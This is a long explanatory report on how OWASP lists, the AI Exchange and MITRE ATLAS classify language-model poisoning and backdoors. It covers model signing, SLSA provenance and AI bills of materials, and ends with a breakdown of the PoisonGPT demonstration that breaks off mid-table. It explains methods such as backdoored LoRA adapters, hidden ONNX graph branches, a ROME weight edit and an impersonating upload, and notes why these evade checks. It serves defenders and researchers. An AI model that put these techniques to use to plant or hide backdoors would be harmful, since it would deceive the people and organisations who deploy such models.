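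The 2025 supply-chain entry covers much of the same material. OWASP opens it by saying that supply-chain vulnerabilities can affect the integrity of training data and models, and its examples include vulnerable pretrained models and vulnerable LoRA adapters. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that changes how a base model behaves, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common method of making one. People often distribute adapters separately because they are much smaller than the models they modify. An attacker can therefore put a backdoor in an adapter without changing the base model, so checking the base model's hash against the publisher's will not reveal it.

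PoisonGPT shows that OWASP's poisoning and supply-chain entries overlap. In this demonstration, researchers altered an open model to assert false facts and uploaded it to Hugging Face. OWASP lists it among the references for the 2025 poisoning entry, while SC Media uses it to introduce OWASP's supply-chain entry.

### The August 2026 list: data or model artifacts

The 2026 definition of poisoning now matches the entry's title. *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, quotes OWASP's new wording, in which an adversary "(or unsafe process) manipulates data or model artifacts". A model artifact is a file or component of a model, such as its weights or an adapter. Editing the weights by hand now clearly counts as poisoning, even if the training data is unchanged.

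The words in brackets also broaden the entry. OWASP describes it as a class of "attacks and failures", so it covers cases where an automated pipeline trains a model on bad data through carelessness, even if nobody intended harm. Such an accident is not a backdoor in the sense used here, because no attacker chose the trigger or the result. A company may therefore report LLM05:2026 findings without having any backdoored models.

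HackerDNA's summary of the 2026 entry lists more points of entry for poisoning than the 2025 text. Poisoning can happen during pre-training, fine-tuning, embedding creation or retrieval augmentation, or wherever a continuously learning system takes in unchecked content. In retrieval augmentation, software looks up documents and adds them to a model's input before it answers. Poisoning those documents changes the answers without changing the model, so deleting them solves the problem. For a poisoned model, HackerDNA's remedies are to recheck the data, retrain the model or replace it. HackerDNA also warns that behavioural tests alone provide weak assurance against a dormant backdoor.

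The supply-chain entry now includes third-party models, datasets, LoRA adapters, conversion pipelines and serving frameworks, according to HackerDNA. A conversion pipeline changes a model from one file format to another, and a serving framework is the software that runs it for users. SC Media's article, produced with OWASP, also lists third-party models, training data, adapters and model artifacts, which attackers could poison, tamper with or replace. Cyber Security News instead lists adapter compromise under poisoning. A malicious adapter can reasonably go under both, but the supply-chain entry is the better first choice because HackerDNA and SC Media both include adapters there.

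Malicious pickling has also moved. OWASP discussed it under poisoning in 2025, and HackerDNA describes it under Supply Chain in 2026. Supply Chain suits it better because the danger comes from loading an untrusted file, not from what the model learned. The same entry includes a warning that safer file formats reduce the risk but don't remove it, since a backdoor can be hidden in the computational graph of an ONNX file, which stores the structure of a network's calculations along with its weights. A hidden branch in that structure is called an architectural backdoor.

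According to HackerDNA, the 2026 list mentions trigger-activated backdoors under poisoning and backdoors in the computational graph under the supply chain. The two categories overlap, because a graph is also a model artifact and so falls within the poisoning definition that Vectra AI quotes. ATLAS is neater, with separate sub-techniques for weights and architecture under a single technique.

### Fine-tuning subversion and artifact trust

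Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a vendor of application-security tools, says that the poisoning entry in the 2026 edition "absorbs fine-tuning subversion" and that the supply-chain entry includes "artifact-trust failure". Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* also uses the phrase about fine-tuning. Neither outlet defines these terms, and neither phrase appears in the definition that Vectra AI quotes, so they are better treated as descriptions of what changed in the 2026 edition than as new categories.

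The term "fine-tuning subversion" adds more to the 2025 entry if it means interference with the fine-tuning process, since that entry already covered poisoned examples in fine-tuning datasets. For example, an attacker might change the settings of a training job, replace the starting model with a backdoored one, or replace the finished weights before the company saves them. The dataset can be clean in each case. The 2026 definition covers these attacks because it includes manipulated model artifacts, whereas the 2025 definition mentions only manipulated data.

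Artifact-trust failure probably means accepting a model, adapter or file without adequate grounds for trusting it. The supply-chain scope that SC Media reports supports this reading, particularly its mention of malicious replacements. For example, a company might check a model carefully when it first adopts it, but have its servers download the latest version from the hub at every restart. If somebody replaces the file, the servers will run the new one without checking it, so the company's procedure is as much at fault as the file.

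If these readings are right, the additions mainly extend the entries to cover steps that data-focused checks miss. They do not help a team decide which entry to use, because both entries apply to a company that downloads a model from someone who tampered with its fine-tuning.

### Where four artifacts belong

The table shows where four things that a company might receive from an attacker fall in the OWASP lists. The 2023 placements of the adapter and the model file are inferred from the scope of the supply-chain entry, since both are third-party components.

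| Artifact | 2023 | 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned dataset | LLM03; also LLM05 if it came from a third party | LLM04; also LLM03 if it came from a third party | LLM05; also LLM04 if it came from a third party |
| Tampered pretrained model | LLM05 | LLM03 and LLM04 | LLM04 and LLM05 |
| Malicious adapter | LLM05 | LLM03; also LLM04 if it contains a backdoor | LLM04; also LLM05 if it contains a backdoor |
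| Malicious model file | LLM05 | LLM04, where OWASP discusses pickling; also LLM03 | LLM04 |

The table has a row for each artifact a company might receive but none for the trigger, because no edition has an entry for it. The closest entry is Prompt Injection (LLM01), the top risk in both recent editions, which OWASP's 2025 summary defines as user prompts altering a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. Read literally, that definition covers a trigger phrase, but a trigger works only on a model that someone has tampered with, which prompt injection doesn't require. An incident team that records a triggered backdoor as LLM01 might tighten its input filters and leave the backdoored model in service.

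### What the merger gained and lost

Merging data and model poisoning into one entry helps a team that has just found a backdoor, because the weights rarely show whether poisoned examples, a malicious training run or direct editing introduced it. With separate entries, the team would have to guess the cause before filing the finding. The merged entry also covers an employee who edits the company's own weights, and it takes up only one of the list's ten places.

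The merger removed a distinction that the team needs when choosing a remedy. If an attacker edited the weights after training, the company can restore a clean copy, assuming it kept one. If the attacker poisoned the dataset, every saved copy of the finished model may contain the backdoor, and retraining on the same data may reintroduce it. HackerDNA's list of remedies includes both retraining and replacement, but the entry's title doesn't indicate which one a particular case needs.

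Poisoning data and editing weights also require different access, so a single likelihood score for LLM05:2026 has to average two likelihoods and may be wrong for both. A company that only runs downloaded models has no training data of its own to poison, but an attacker could still poison its suppliers' data.

On balance, the merger was sensible for a list of ten risks meant to make developers aware of a problem, but it works less well for classifying incident records. A team can recover most of the lost detail by noting in each record whether the attacker changed data, weights, architecture or program code, with "unknown" as an option.

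A similar habit would deal with the overlap between poisoning and the supply chain. Supply Chain (LLM04:2026) describes how the problem reached the company, and Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05:2026) describes what is wrong with the model. Both apply to the backdoored mail filter from the hub. Only LLM05:2026 applies if the company's own employee plants the backdoor, and only LLM04:2026 applies if the company installs a malicious software package. HackerDNA's account of LLM04:2026 includes "slopsquatting", in which attackers register package names that coding assistants tend to invent. Because the entry is so broad, a total for LLM04:2026 could consist entirely of ordinary software problems, which is another reason to record the nature of the fault separately.

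### The Machine Learning Security Top 10

OWASP's Machine Learning Security Top 10 keeps data and model poisoning apart. This list covers machine learning generally, including image classifiers and fraud detectors, and Vectra AI describes it as a version 0.3 draft of the 2023 edition. Five of its ten entries are relevant to backdoors:

- ML02:2023, Data Poisoning Attack, covers manipulation of the training data.
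- ML06:2023, AI Supply Chain Attacks, covers modification or replacement of the models and libraries that a system uses.
- ML07:2023, Transfer Learning Attack, covers an attacker who trains a model on one task and fine-tunes it on another to make it misbehave.
- ML08:2023, Model Skewing, covers changes to the distribution of the training data, for instance through false feedback.
- ML10:2023, Model Poisoning, covers manipulation of the model's parameters.

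Vectra AI attributes the separation of ML02 and ML10 to federated learning, where a participant can submit a harmful update without altering any data. This illustrates the difference well, but OWASP's definition of ML10 also covers editing the weights of a finished model.

The additional entries make the list more precise but create new overlaps. The traffic-sign detector in *BadNets* qualifies for ML02 because Gu and colleagues trained it on altered images. ML06 also applies, since their threat model has a customer outsourcing the training. When they reused the detector for Swedish signs, part of the backdoor's effect carried over, which comes close to ML07. But there the innocent customer does the later training, whereas in OWASP's definition the attacker does. A backdoor that carries over this way is a consequence of how people reuse models, and it is not obvious that it needs its own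 entry.

OWASP did not carry this split over into its LLM lists. The 2025 poisoning entry does cite ML07:2023, and ATLAS technique AML.T0018 under its former name, Backdoor ML Model, as a Japanese translation of the entry shows. That ATLAS technique is now the much broader Manipulate AI Model.

### The AI Exchange: poisoning by location

The OWASP AI Exchange is a continuously updated guide to threats and controls for all kinds of AI. It groups threats by whether they arise during development, through use of the model, or through attacks on the running system. The August 2025 edition has four entries for poisoning, divided by where the attacker intervenes. Three concern development: data poisoning (3.1.1), model poisoning in the development environment (3.1.2) and supply-chain model poisoning (3.1.3). The fourth, runtime model poisoning (4.2), covers manipulation of a deployed model or of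 its input and output logic.

This division removes much of the overlap in the Top 10. A tampered model from a hub is supply-chain model poisoning, a single entry that covers both how the model arrived and what is wrong with it. An attack falls under 3.1.2 if an employee edits the company's weights before release, and under 4.2 if an intruder replaces them on a production server. An altered prompt template, one of the newest additions to ATLAS, also fits naturally under 4.2 because a template is part of a model's input logic.

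The Exchange also has an entry for using a backdoor, Section 2.1.3, Evasion after data poisoning. This section is among the threats through use, so the Exchange separates planting a backdoor from activating it, much as ATLAS does. The section's title mentions only data poisoning, but a trigger works the same way when the attacker has edited the weights by hand, so it would make sense for the section to include that case.

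The next table compares the three schemes on attacks that differ by location.

| Attack | LLM Top 10, 2026 | Machine Learning Security Top 10 | AI Exchange, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | LLM05 | ML02 | 3.1.1 |
| Backdoored model from a hub | LLM04 and LLM05 | ML06 and ML10 | 3.1.3 |
| Weights changed during development | LLM05 | ML10 | 3.1.2 |
| Weights replaced in production | LLM05 | ML10 | 4.2 |
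| Trigger sent to the model | No specific entry | No specific entry | 2.1.3 |

A company that finds a backdoor in its running filter may not know whether an intruder changed the weights last week or the supplier delivered them that way. It can record the poisoning immediately under the Top 10, but the Exchange classifies attacks by location, so the company must first investigate where the poisoning happened. This is usually worth doing because the company also learns which systems the attacker can reach.

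OWASP AI Exchange's *0. AI Security Overview*, from a newer edition, divides responsibility according to whether an organisation uses a hosted model, runs a model from an outside source, or trains or adapts one. A customer of a hosted service has to rely on the supplier for the model's integrity. An organisation that runs a downloaded model is responsible for choosing the model and for the integrity of its files, and one that trains or fine-tunes a model is also responsible for the data and the training pipeline. Many products combine these arrangements, so the Exchange recommends recording responsibilities for each component separately.

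The same overview describes the LLM Top 10 as an intentionally incomplete list meant to raise awareness quickly. This is a fair defence of its broad entries, but also a reason not to use the list alone as a checklist for model tampering.

### Models as components and models as actors

In December 2025, OWASP added the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. It covers models that act through software tools, often over many steps. OWASP's project leads separate this list from the 2026 LLM list by the model's role. In the LLM list, the model is a component inside an application. Once it becomes an actor with tools, memory between sessions and downstream consequences, "the risk moves to the OWASP Agentic Top 10", they said in a statement quoted by Help Net Security.

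Several agentic entries are related to backdoors. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) covers tools and other components that an agent obtains from third parties. Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) covers false or malicious information in what an agent remembers or reads. Rogue Agents (ASI10) covers agents that deviate from their intended purpose. The poisoning in ASI06 differs from the poisoning that backdoors a model, because an agent's memory can be corrupted while the model's weights are unchanged. Clearing the memory may fix the first problem but would not remove a backdoor in the weights.

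The boundary makes sense for assessing consequences. If the mail filter only sorts messages, its backdoor lets an attacker's message through. If the same model can also forward mail, the backdoor might send confidential messages to an outsider. The company then needs controls on what the model can do, and the agentic list is more useful for choosing them.

It makes less sense for describing the backdoor, since connecting a model to an email account does not change its weights. Taken literally, the project leads' statement would put the same downloaded file on the LLM list at a company that uses it to sort mail and on the agentic list at a company that lets it send mail. The LLM list itself is not that strict, because its third entry, Excessive Agency, covers models that can use tools. Invicti describes the two lists as complementary and says that Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption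 explicitly cross-reference the agentic list. For a backdoored model inside an agent, it is practical to cite LLM05:2026 for the fault, LLM04:2026 if the model came from outside, and whichever agentic entries describe what the model can do once triggered.

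## Model signing, SLSA and bills of materials

Three kinds of record help a company decide whether to trust a model it receives. A signature shows who released its files, SLSA provenance describes how they were made, and an AI bill of materials lists what went into them. All three come from ordinary software, where tampering usually means changed code. A poisoned dataset can put a backdoor into a model without making any of these records false.

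### Signing a model, step by step

Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced version 1.0 of the OpenSSF project's model-signing software in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, in April 2025. The project has since turned the signature format into a specification called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The format uses ordinary public-key cryptography, in which the signer signs with a private key and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

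The steps below follow *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, and *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group.

1. The software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads.
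2. It collects the file names and hashes in a list called a manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into a standard form, so that the same contents always give the same bytes, and signs it.
4. It saves the signature in a separate file and leaves the model files unchanged.
5. The user runs the verification program on the model and its signature, and states which identity should have signed it.
6. The program checks the signature and the identity, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. A single mismatch makes verification fail.

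One signature over a manifest is easier to manage than a separate signature for each file. It also lets users check only the files they need, which CoSAI considers useful because hubs often offer the same model in several formats.

Step 5 is easy to neglect. An attacker can sign a backdoored model with a valid signature of their own, so a company has to decide in advance whose signature it expects.

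Publishers can sign models with a long-lived key, but anyone who steals the key can use it to sign malicious models. The project recommends Sigstore, a free signing service, as the default. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the training system proves its identity through OpenID Connect, a common login protocol, and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log. According to Google (2025), this log rules out split-view attacks, in which different users receive different models under the same name. The log can also expose an employee who signs an unauthorised model in the company's name, but only if someone at the company monitors it.

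CoSAI recommends signing model files as soon as training produces them. If a publisher signs only at upload, an insider could change or replace the files beforehand and they would still get a valid signature. CoSAI also recommends verifying the files immediately before loading the model into memory.

### SLSA's threats and build levels

A signature doesn't show how the publisher made the files. SLSA covers that process. Version 1.2 labels, from A to I, the points where an attacker can interfere with software, and treats attacks on dependencies, the outside components that go into a build, as a further category. The second column of the table below applies these threats to the hypothetical mail filter, and the third summarises what SLSA offers against them.

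| Threat | Mail-filter equivalent | Help from SLSA 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Producer | The publisher plants the backdoor | None for closed-source products |
| B. Authoring and reviewing | An employee adds a malicious change to the training code | Review by a second person |
| C. Source code management | An intruder changes the code in its repository | Stronger protection of the repository |
| D. External build parameters | Someone trains from different code than the publisher announced | Provenance identifies the code used |
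| E. Build process | An intruder alters the training run | Higher build levels |
| F. Artifact publication | A thief uploads other weights with stolen credentials | Provenance does not match |
| G. Distribution channel | A mirror site supplies other weights | Provenance does not match |
| H. Package selection | The company downloads a model with a similar name | Indirect only |
| I. Usage | The company deploys the filter with a default password | None |
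| Dependencies | The dataset or base model is already poisoned | SLSA applied to each dependency in turn |

Provenance here means an attestation, a signed statement about an artifact. It identifies the finished artifact by its hash and names the build platform, the process and the main inputs. The build levels differ in how hard this statement is to forge:

- **Build L0** has no requirements.
- **Build L1** requires provenance, but it may be unsigned and is trivial to forge.
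- **Build L2** requires a hosted build platform to generate and sign the provenance, which protects against changes after the build.
- **Build L3** requires the platform to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key away from the steps that the developer controls. This protects against tampering during the build.

As with signatures, somebody has to compare the provenance with what it should contain. An authentic provenance statement may show that an unknown platform built the filter from an unknown repository, which can be a good reason to reject the file.

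### A training run as a build

In 2023, Google proposed applying SLSA to machine learning by treating a training run as a build and the training data as a dependency. The training platform would produce provenance just as a build platform does for ordinary software. Google argued that SLSA needed no special extensions and would cover attacks that signing does not, such as a compromised training process.

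According to the same proposal, SLSA needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models, but existing SLSA build platforms were a simple solution for training that does not need GPUs or TPUs, the specialised processors used for most large models. Google's experimental tools supported only smaller models. The idea was sound, but these platforms and tools did not cover most language-model training.

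The dataset problem remains in version 1.2. Even at Build L3, SLSA requires a complete list only of external parameters, the inputs that the developer specifies when starting a build. The list of dependencies that the build fetches is "best effort". If the developer specifies the dataset by its web address, the address must appear in the provenance, but a hash of the downloaded data might not. If the training script finds the data itself, the dataset might not appear in the provenance at all. A buyer should ask for dataset hashes, even from a publisher that has reached L3.

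### What an AI bill of materials records

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation.

CycloneDX 1.5, released in 2023, added support for listing a machine-learning model as a component and attaching a model card to it. The card can record the model's task, architecture, training datasets, test results and known limitations. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, added separate profiles for AI systems and datasets. The AI profile covers details such as training methods and performance measures, and the dataset profile covers how people collected and processed the data. SPDX can also record which datasets a model was trained on.

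CycloneDX is also an Ecma International standard, ECMA-424. CoSAI cites the 2021 ISO edition of SPDX, which predates the AI and dataset profiles. A supplier could therefore meet a contract for "ISO-standard SPDX" with a document that lacks those profiles.

Bills of materials and provenance overlap, but SLSA distinguishes them by detail and purpose. A bill of materials describes a product's components in enough detail to look up their licences and known vulnerabilities. Provenance describes the build in less detail but comes from the build platform. A publisher can write anything in a bill of materials, so a signed account of how the bill was generated makes it more credible.

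None of this reveals whether a dataset is poisoned. An entry that correctly lists the name, version and size of a poisoned collection of emails looks just like an entry for a clean one.

### One mail filter, two attacks

Suppose an honest publisher fine-tunes an open language model on a public collection of emails to make a mail filter. The publisher releases the filter on a model hub with its signature, SLSA provenance and a bill of materials. A company downloads the filter and checks all three.

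In the first attack, someone breaks into the publisher's hub account and replaces the weights with a backdoored version. The new file's hash does not match the one in the signed manifest or the one in the provenance. The attacker can sign the replacement, but cannot sign it as the publisher without also taking over the publisher's signing identity. The company therefore rejects the filter.

In the second attack, someone adds poisoned emails to the public collection months before the publisher downloads it. The publisher trains the filter, tests it on ordinary mail and signs it. Every hash matches, the provenance correctly names the collection and the training platform, and the bill of materials lists the right version of the data. The company accepts the backdoored filter because it is exactly the model the publisher signed.

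Moving the publisher from Build L1 to L3 would not help, since nobody tampered with the build. The next table adds two intermediate cases.

| Attack | Signature | SLSA provenance | Bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights replaced after signing | Fails | Hash does not match | Helps only if it lists file hashes |
| Training run altered by an intruder | Passes | L3 makes the attack much harder | Unchanged |
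| Dataset replaced after review but before training | Passes | Shows the wrong dataset hash, if it records one | Shows the wrong hash, if it records one |
| Dataset poisoned at its source | Passes | Accurate | Accurate |

The third row shows that provenance can partly protect data. Comparing hashes would reveal whether the publisher trained on a different copy of the collection from the one it reviewed. This protects against poisoned data only if the reviewed copy was clean.

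Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, uses the attack on the software company SolarWinds to explain why signing is not enough. The company's backdoored libraries went undetected for months, partly because they carried a valid certificate. Pearcy recommends scanning models as well as signing them, though scanners mainly look for malicious code and known weaknesses in files. The comparison with SolarWinds is incomplete because those attackers had compromised the build platform, which is threat E and the main concern of Build L3. Poisoned data can produce a signed, backdoored model even on an uncompromised build platform.

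CoSAI notes that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training process and data. It tells producers to add rigorous testing and validation. SLSA does not cover code quality or organisations that intentionally produce malicious software, so it does not address a developer that backdoors its own model and then signs it.

SLSA addresses bad dependencies by applying the same checks to the dependencies themselves. Those checks would catch an email collection that someone altered after its maintainers released it, but not poisoned messages that a contributor submitted through the normal process, because the collection's provenance would be accurate too.

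### Why training fits the build model badly

With conventional software, a user can sometimes repeat the build on an independent platform and compare the two files. SLSA permits this check but does not require it, partly because some builds are hard to reproduce.

Training is especially hard to verify by repetition. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a regulator would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined to repeat every training run. Small variations in the hardware's calculations also mean that no two runs end with identical weights, so a different hash is not evidence of tampering. If the dataset was poisoned, even an exact repetition would reproduce the backdoor.

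SLSA's definition of a source does not suit scraped data. It defines a source as something that people directly wrote or reviewed, and it does not trace origins back any further. This works for program code, which developers can read before they build it, but nobody training a language model reads the millions of web pages in its dataset. The developer can use a hash to identify exactly what the crawler downloaded, but the hash does not show who wrote each page or why.

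Models can also be built from a long series of earlier models. Someone may fine-tune a model, merge its weights with those of two others, and publish the result for someone else to fine-tune. SLSA levels do not carry over between these steps. A filter built at L3 can have a base model with no provenance, and there is no combined level for the two. According to SLSA, levels are separate because requiring the same level of every dependency would force producers to start at the very beginning of the supply chain before anyone downstream could qualify.

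CoSAI proposes signature chaining, in which signed records link each model to the models and data it came from. This is the second of CoSAI's three maturity levels; the first covers only file integrity, and the third adds automatic policy checks and detailed claims about training. CoSAI expects gaps in these chains where an earlier publisher supplied no attestations, so users will need a fallback that preserves partial verification.

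Model metadata currently has large gaps. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and reports that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. The first figure is hard to interpret, since a model trained from scratch has no base model to name. The second is clearer evidence of missing information, because practically every trained model used some data.

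Even a simple format change produces a new file that the original signature doesn't cover. For example, quantization, the subject of *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory. CoSAI tells whoever makes the conversion to sign the new version. That signature identifies the converter but doesn't prove that the new weights came from the signed ones.

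### Proving what a model learned from

Some researchers want developers to prove what data they trained a model on instead of only stating it. Choi and colleagues define proof-of-training-data as any procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. In their scheme, the trainer gives the verifier the data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

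Their main test relies on short-term memorisation. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text. For a training passage d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

The value tends to peak just after the model trains on d and then decline, so a verifier can check whether each checkpoint shows fresh memorisation of the data that the trainer claims to have just used. The protocol also derives the initial weights and the data order from a hash of the dataset, which makes it difficult to invent a different dataset afterwards. If a segment looks suspicious, the verifier can retrain it and check whether the result is close to the reported checkpoint, allowing for hardware noise.

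The main experiments used a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Testing 1% of the data in each segment would take about 1.3% of the original training computation. The experiments also simulated a dishonest trainer who secretly added programming code amounting to 5% of one segment. The memorisation test did not detect the addition, because a verifier cannot test passages it does not know about. But the weights changed by an unusually large amount during that segment, and retraining the segment exposed the discrepancy.

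That is good evidence against large omissions or additions of data, but not against backdoors. Choi and colleagues say their method does not detect small additions and cannot "spot inserted backdoors". It also misses small direct edits to the weights.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a later system that comes much closer to catching secret poisoning. The system records a signed fingerprint of the weights and data at every training update, then replays a random sample of the updates to check them. It saves each update's calculation in a form it can replay exactly, which avoids the problem of inexact repetition. On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long. The system detected undeclared data with near certainty at the amounts Liu and Sharma considered enough for effective poisoning, even when it replayed 1% of updates.

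Such a check is much more likely to detect tampering when many updates are altered. If each altered update has an independent 1% chance of being replayed, the verifier has a 63% chance of catching at least one out of 100, and more than 99% out of 500. Liu and Sharma spread the altered data evenly over the run in their tests, but an attacker who packed it into a few updates would give the verifier fewer chances to catch it. The practical version also assumes that the trainer cannot forge or modify the obfuscated program that does the recording.

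Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle provide stronger guarantees without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to a dataset and weights, proves that training on the dataset produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions about them. According to the survey, training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model because it is long, often randomised and requires far more computation. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) instead suggests protecting confidentiality by running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

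All of this work mainly targets trainers who lie about what they did. The publisher of the poisoned mail filter told the truth about its training, so even a perfect proof would only confirm that the filter learned from the public email collection, including the poisoned messages.

### Tracing poison and recalling models

Proponents of provenance reply that it still helps after someone discovers the poisoning. CoSAI expects auditors to trace a faulty model back through its records to the compromised data. Google similarly argued that when machine-learning software has a flaw, provenance would show which models needed retraining. In OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Mihai Maruseac of Google says tamper-proof, verifiable records would let people "inspect the ML supply chain immediately in case of incidents".

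This could work quite well for the mail filter. Suppose a researcher finds poisoned messages in version 3 of the email collection. The publisher searches its provenance records for that version's hash and finds the affected model. Companies search their bills of materials for the model and stop using it.

The reply is strongest when an outsider poisons a public dataset, which signatures miss, because the publisher is usually honest and has no reason to falsify its records. Liu and Sharma's system could narrow the recall further, because it can show that a particular sample was not used in a fully open training run. A publisher who had left out the poisoned messages could then prove that its model did not need to be withdrawn.

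A recall still depends on someone finding the backdoor, which the attacker can use until then, and on records of what people did with the model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable and found that people had fine-tuned 136 of them into 419 further models. It also found 1,239 web applications on Hugging Face that used at least one flagged model, and references to flagged models in 5,040 code repositories. A recall notice that reached only the owners of derived models would therefore miss most of the known users. Private copies and undeclared derivatives are harder to find and may be more numerous.

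Provenance is worth having because it reduces the damage from a poisoned dataset, but it rarely prevents that damage. Buyers should not treat a complete set of records as evidence that a model has no backdoor.

### Adoption by model hubs

The best-documented deployment is NVIDIA's. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has put an OMS signature on every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. It signs each version of a model separately as part of the publishing process. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, from October 2026, still cites the NGC Catalog as its example of a hub with signed models.

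The status of OMS on Google's Kaggle hub is less clear. OpenSSF lists Kaggle among the hubs with OMS but also calls the work there a prototype and an experiment, and Pearcy described Kaggle as prototyping in July 2025. In the prototype, the hub signs each model during upload with the uploader's identity, checks the signature and displays the result. This requires almost no effort from publishers, which probably matters more for adoption than technical refinements. But the signature cannot reveal a change made before the upload, and users still have to trust the hub's displayed result unless they download the signature and check it themselves.

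Sigstore names Hugging Face as a hub that could integrate the signing library, but neither CoSAI nor OpenSSF lists it as having done so. Individual publishers can still upload signature files to Hugging Face alongside their models. Counting these files would not show how well signing works. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which covered Hugging Face, treated the quality of signatures separately from their number.

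Adoption of signed training records is further behind. Maruseac and colleagues say the OMS format should include training-data sources in future, and CoSAI expects the software to support signed provenance in later releases. For now, a company that downloads a signed model can usually verify who signed it and that the files are intact, but it generally has to ask the publisher which version of which dataset the model was trained on.

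## PoisonGPT placed in each framework

In 2023, Mithril Security changed one fact in an open language model and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that closely resembled the original developer's. The demonstration, PoisonGPT, combines a weight edit, an impersonation, a download and a false answer, and the frameworks classify these parts differently. MITRE has published a breakdown of the case, so it can also be used to test crosswalks between ATLAS and the OWASP list.

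### One changed fact

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J-6B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, using Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a factual association in a trained model without retraining it. Their edit request specified a sentence pattern, the subject "first man who landed on the moon" and the new ending "Yuri Gagarin". The correct answer is Neil Armstrong.

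ROME treats one of the network's weight matrices, W, as a store of associations. It replaces W with W + uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors. For an internal signal x, this changes the layer's output by u(vᵀx). ROME chooses v so that vᵀx is large when x represents the chosen subject and close to zero for most other subjects, and chooses u to push the model towards the new ending. Many numbers in the matrix change slightly, but the model's answers should change noticeably only when a prompt concerns that subject. The wording of the prompt matters less. In Huynh and Hardouin's example, a model taught that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome then answers other questions about the tower as if it were there.

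Mithril Security compared the edited model with the original on ToxiGen, a benchmark for recognising toxic statements, and found a 0.1% difference in accuracy. It concluded that a hub that tested models before accepting them would have accepted the edited model if it accepted the original. That is true of a hub that uses ToxiGen, but the result is weak evidence that the edit left everything else intact, because ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of history. A history benchmark might not have helped much either. If one of its 1,000 questions was about the moon landing, the edit would lower the score by only 0.1 percentage points, and a tester would have to read the individual answers to notice the error.

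Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model to a new account called EleuterAI, leaving out the "h" in EleutherAI. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to the real account, so the attack depended on users mistyping or misreading the name. In their scenario, a school builds a history chatbot on the model and a student asks it about the moon landing.

Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril publicly admitted that the model was malicious. Mithril then offered a copy under its own name for testing. In a news report held by the AI Incident Database, Huynh said that the company had been in contact with Hugging Face before the upload but had not mentioned it. He called the model mostly educational, since it was not very powerful and was essentially the same as the original except in what it said about the moon landing.

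Mithril was also about to launch AICert, a tool for proving which data and code produced a model, and the article invited readers to join the waiting list. The company therefore had a commercial reason to present the problem as a lack of provenance.

### Whether it is a backdoor

PoisonGPT has no separate trigger, such as a phrase or pattern that an attacker adds to the question. Anyone who asks who first walked on the moon, including a tester, should get the false answer.

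The argument for calling PoisonGPT a backdoor relies on the two formal conditions in *BadNets*. If every question about the first man on the moon counts as containing the trigger, an edit that works as intended meets both conditions, because the model passes the buyer's test and answers each of those questions wrongly. But on this reading, any narrow false belief that somebody plants in a model is a backdoor, and a tester can no longer tell from the term whether asking the obvious question is enough to find it.

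A more useful test is whether the model still handles the same task correctly when the trigger is absent. The detector in *BadNets* recognised stop signs that had no sticker. PoisonGPT has no comparable trigger-free case, because its edit is meant to replace Armstrong however the question is worded. A topic can still be a trigger under this test. The customer-service model that gives out a fraudulent phone number when asked about refunds could give the right number in every other conversation.

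PoisonGPT is therefore better described as model poisoning without a trigger. Synacktiv, a security firm, describes the more dangerous case of a downloaded model that produces malicious code or disinformation only when a specific trigger appears in its context. Mithril could have built a similar model by training GPT-J to name Gagarin only when the question contained an odd phrase. A set of history questions would expose PoisonGPT but probably not that version.

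MITRE's case studies are consistent with this reading. Its account of PoisonGPT has no step for inserting a trigger. In another case study, AML.CS0013, researchers added a trigger detector to models inside mobile apps. MITRE recorded the visual trigger in front of the camera under the technique Insert Backdoor Trigger.

### Seven steps in ATLAS

PoisonGPT is case study AML.CS0019. MITRE's July 2026 data (version 2026.07) divides it into seven steps.

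| Step | Event | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers download GPT-J-6B | Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Models (AML.T0002.001) | Resource Development |
| 2 | They edit the weights with ROME | Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | AI Attack Staging |
| 3 | They compare ToxiGen scores | Verify Attack (AML.T0042) | AI Attack Staging |
| 4 | They upload the model under a similar name | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models (AML.T0115.001) | Resource Development |
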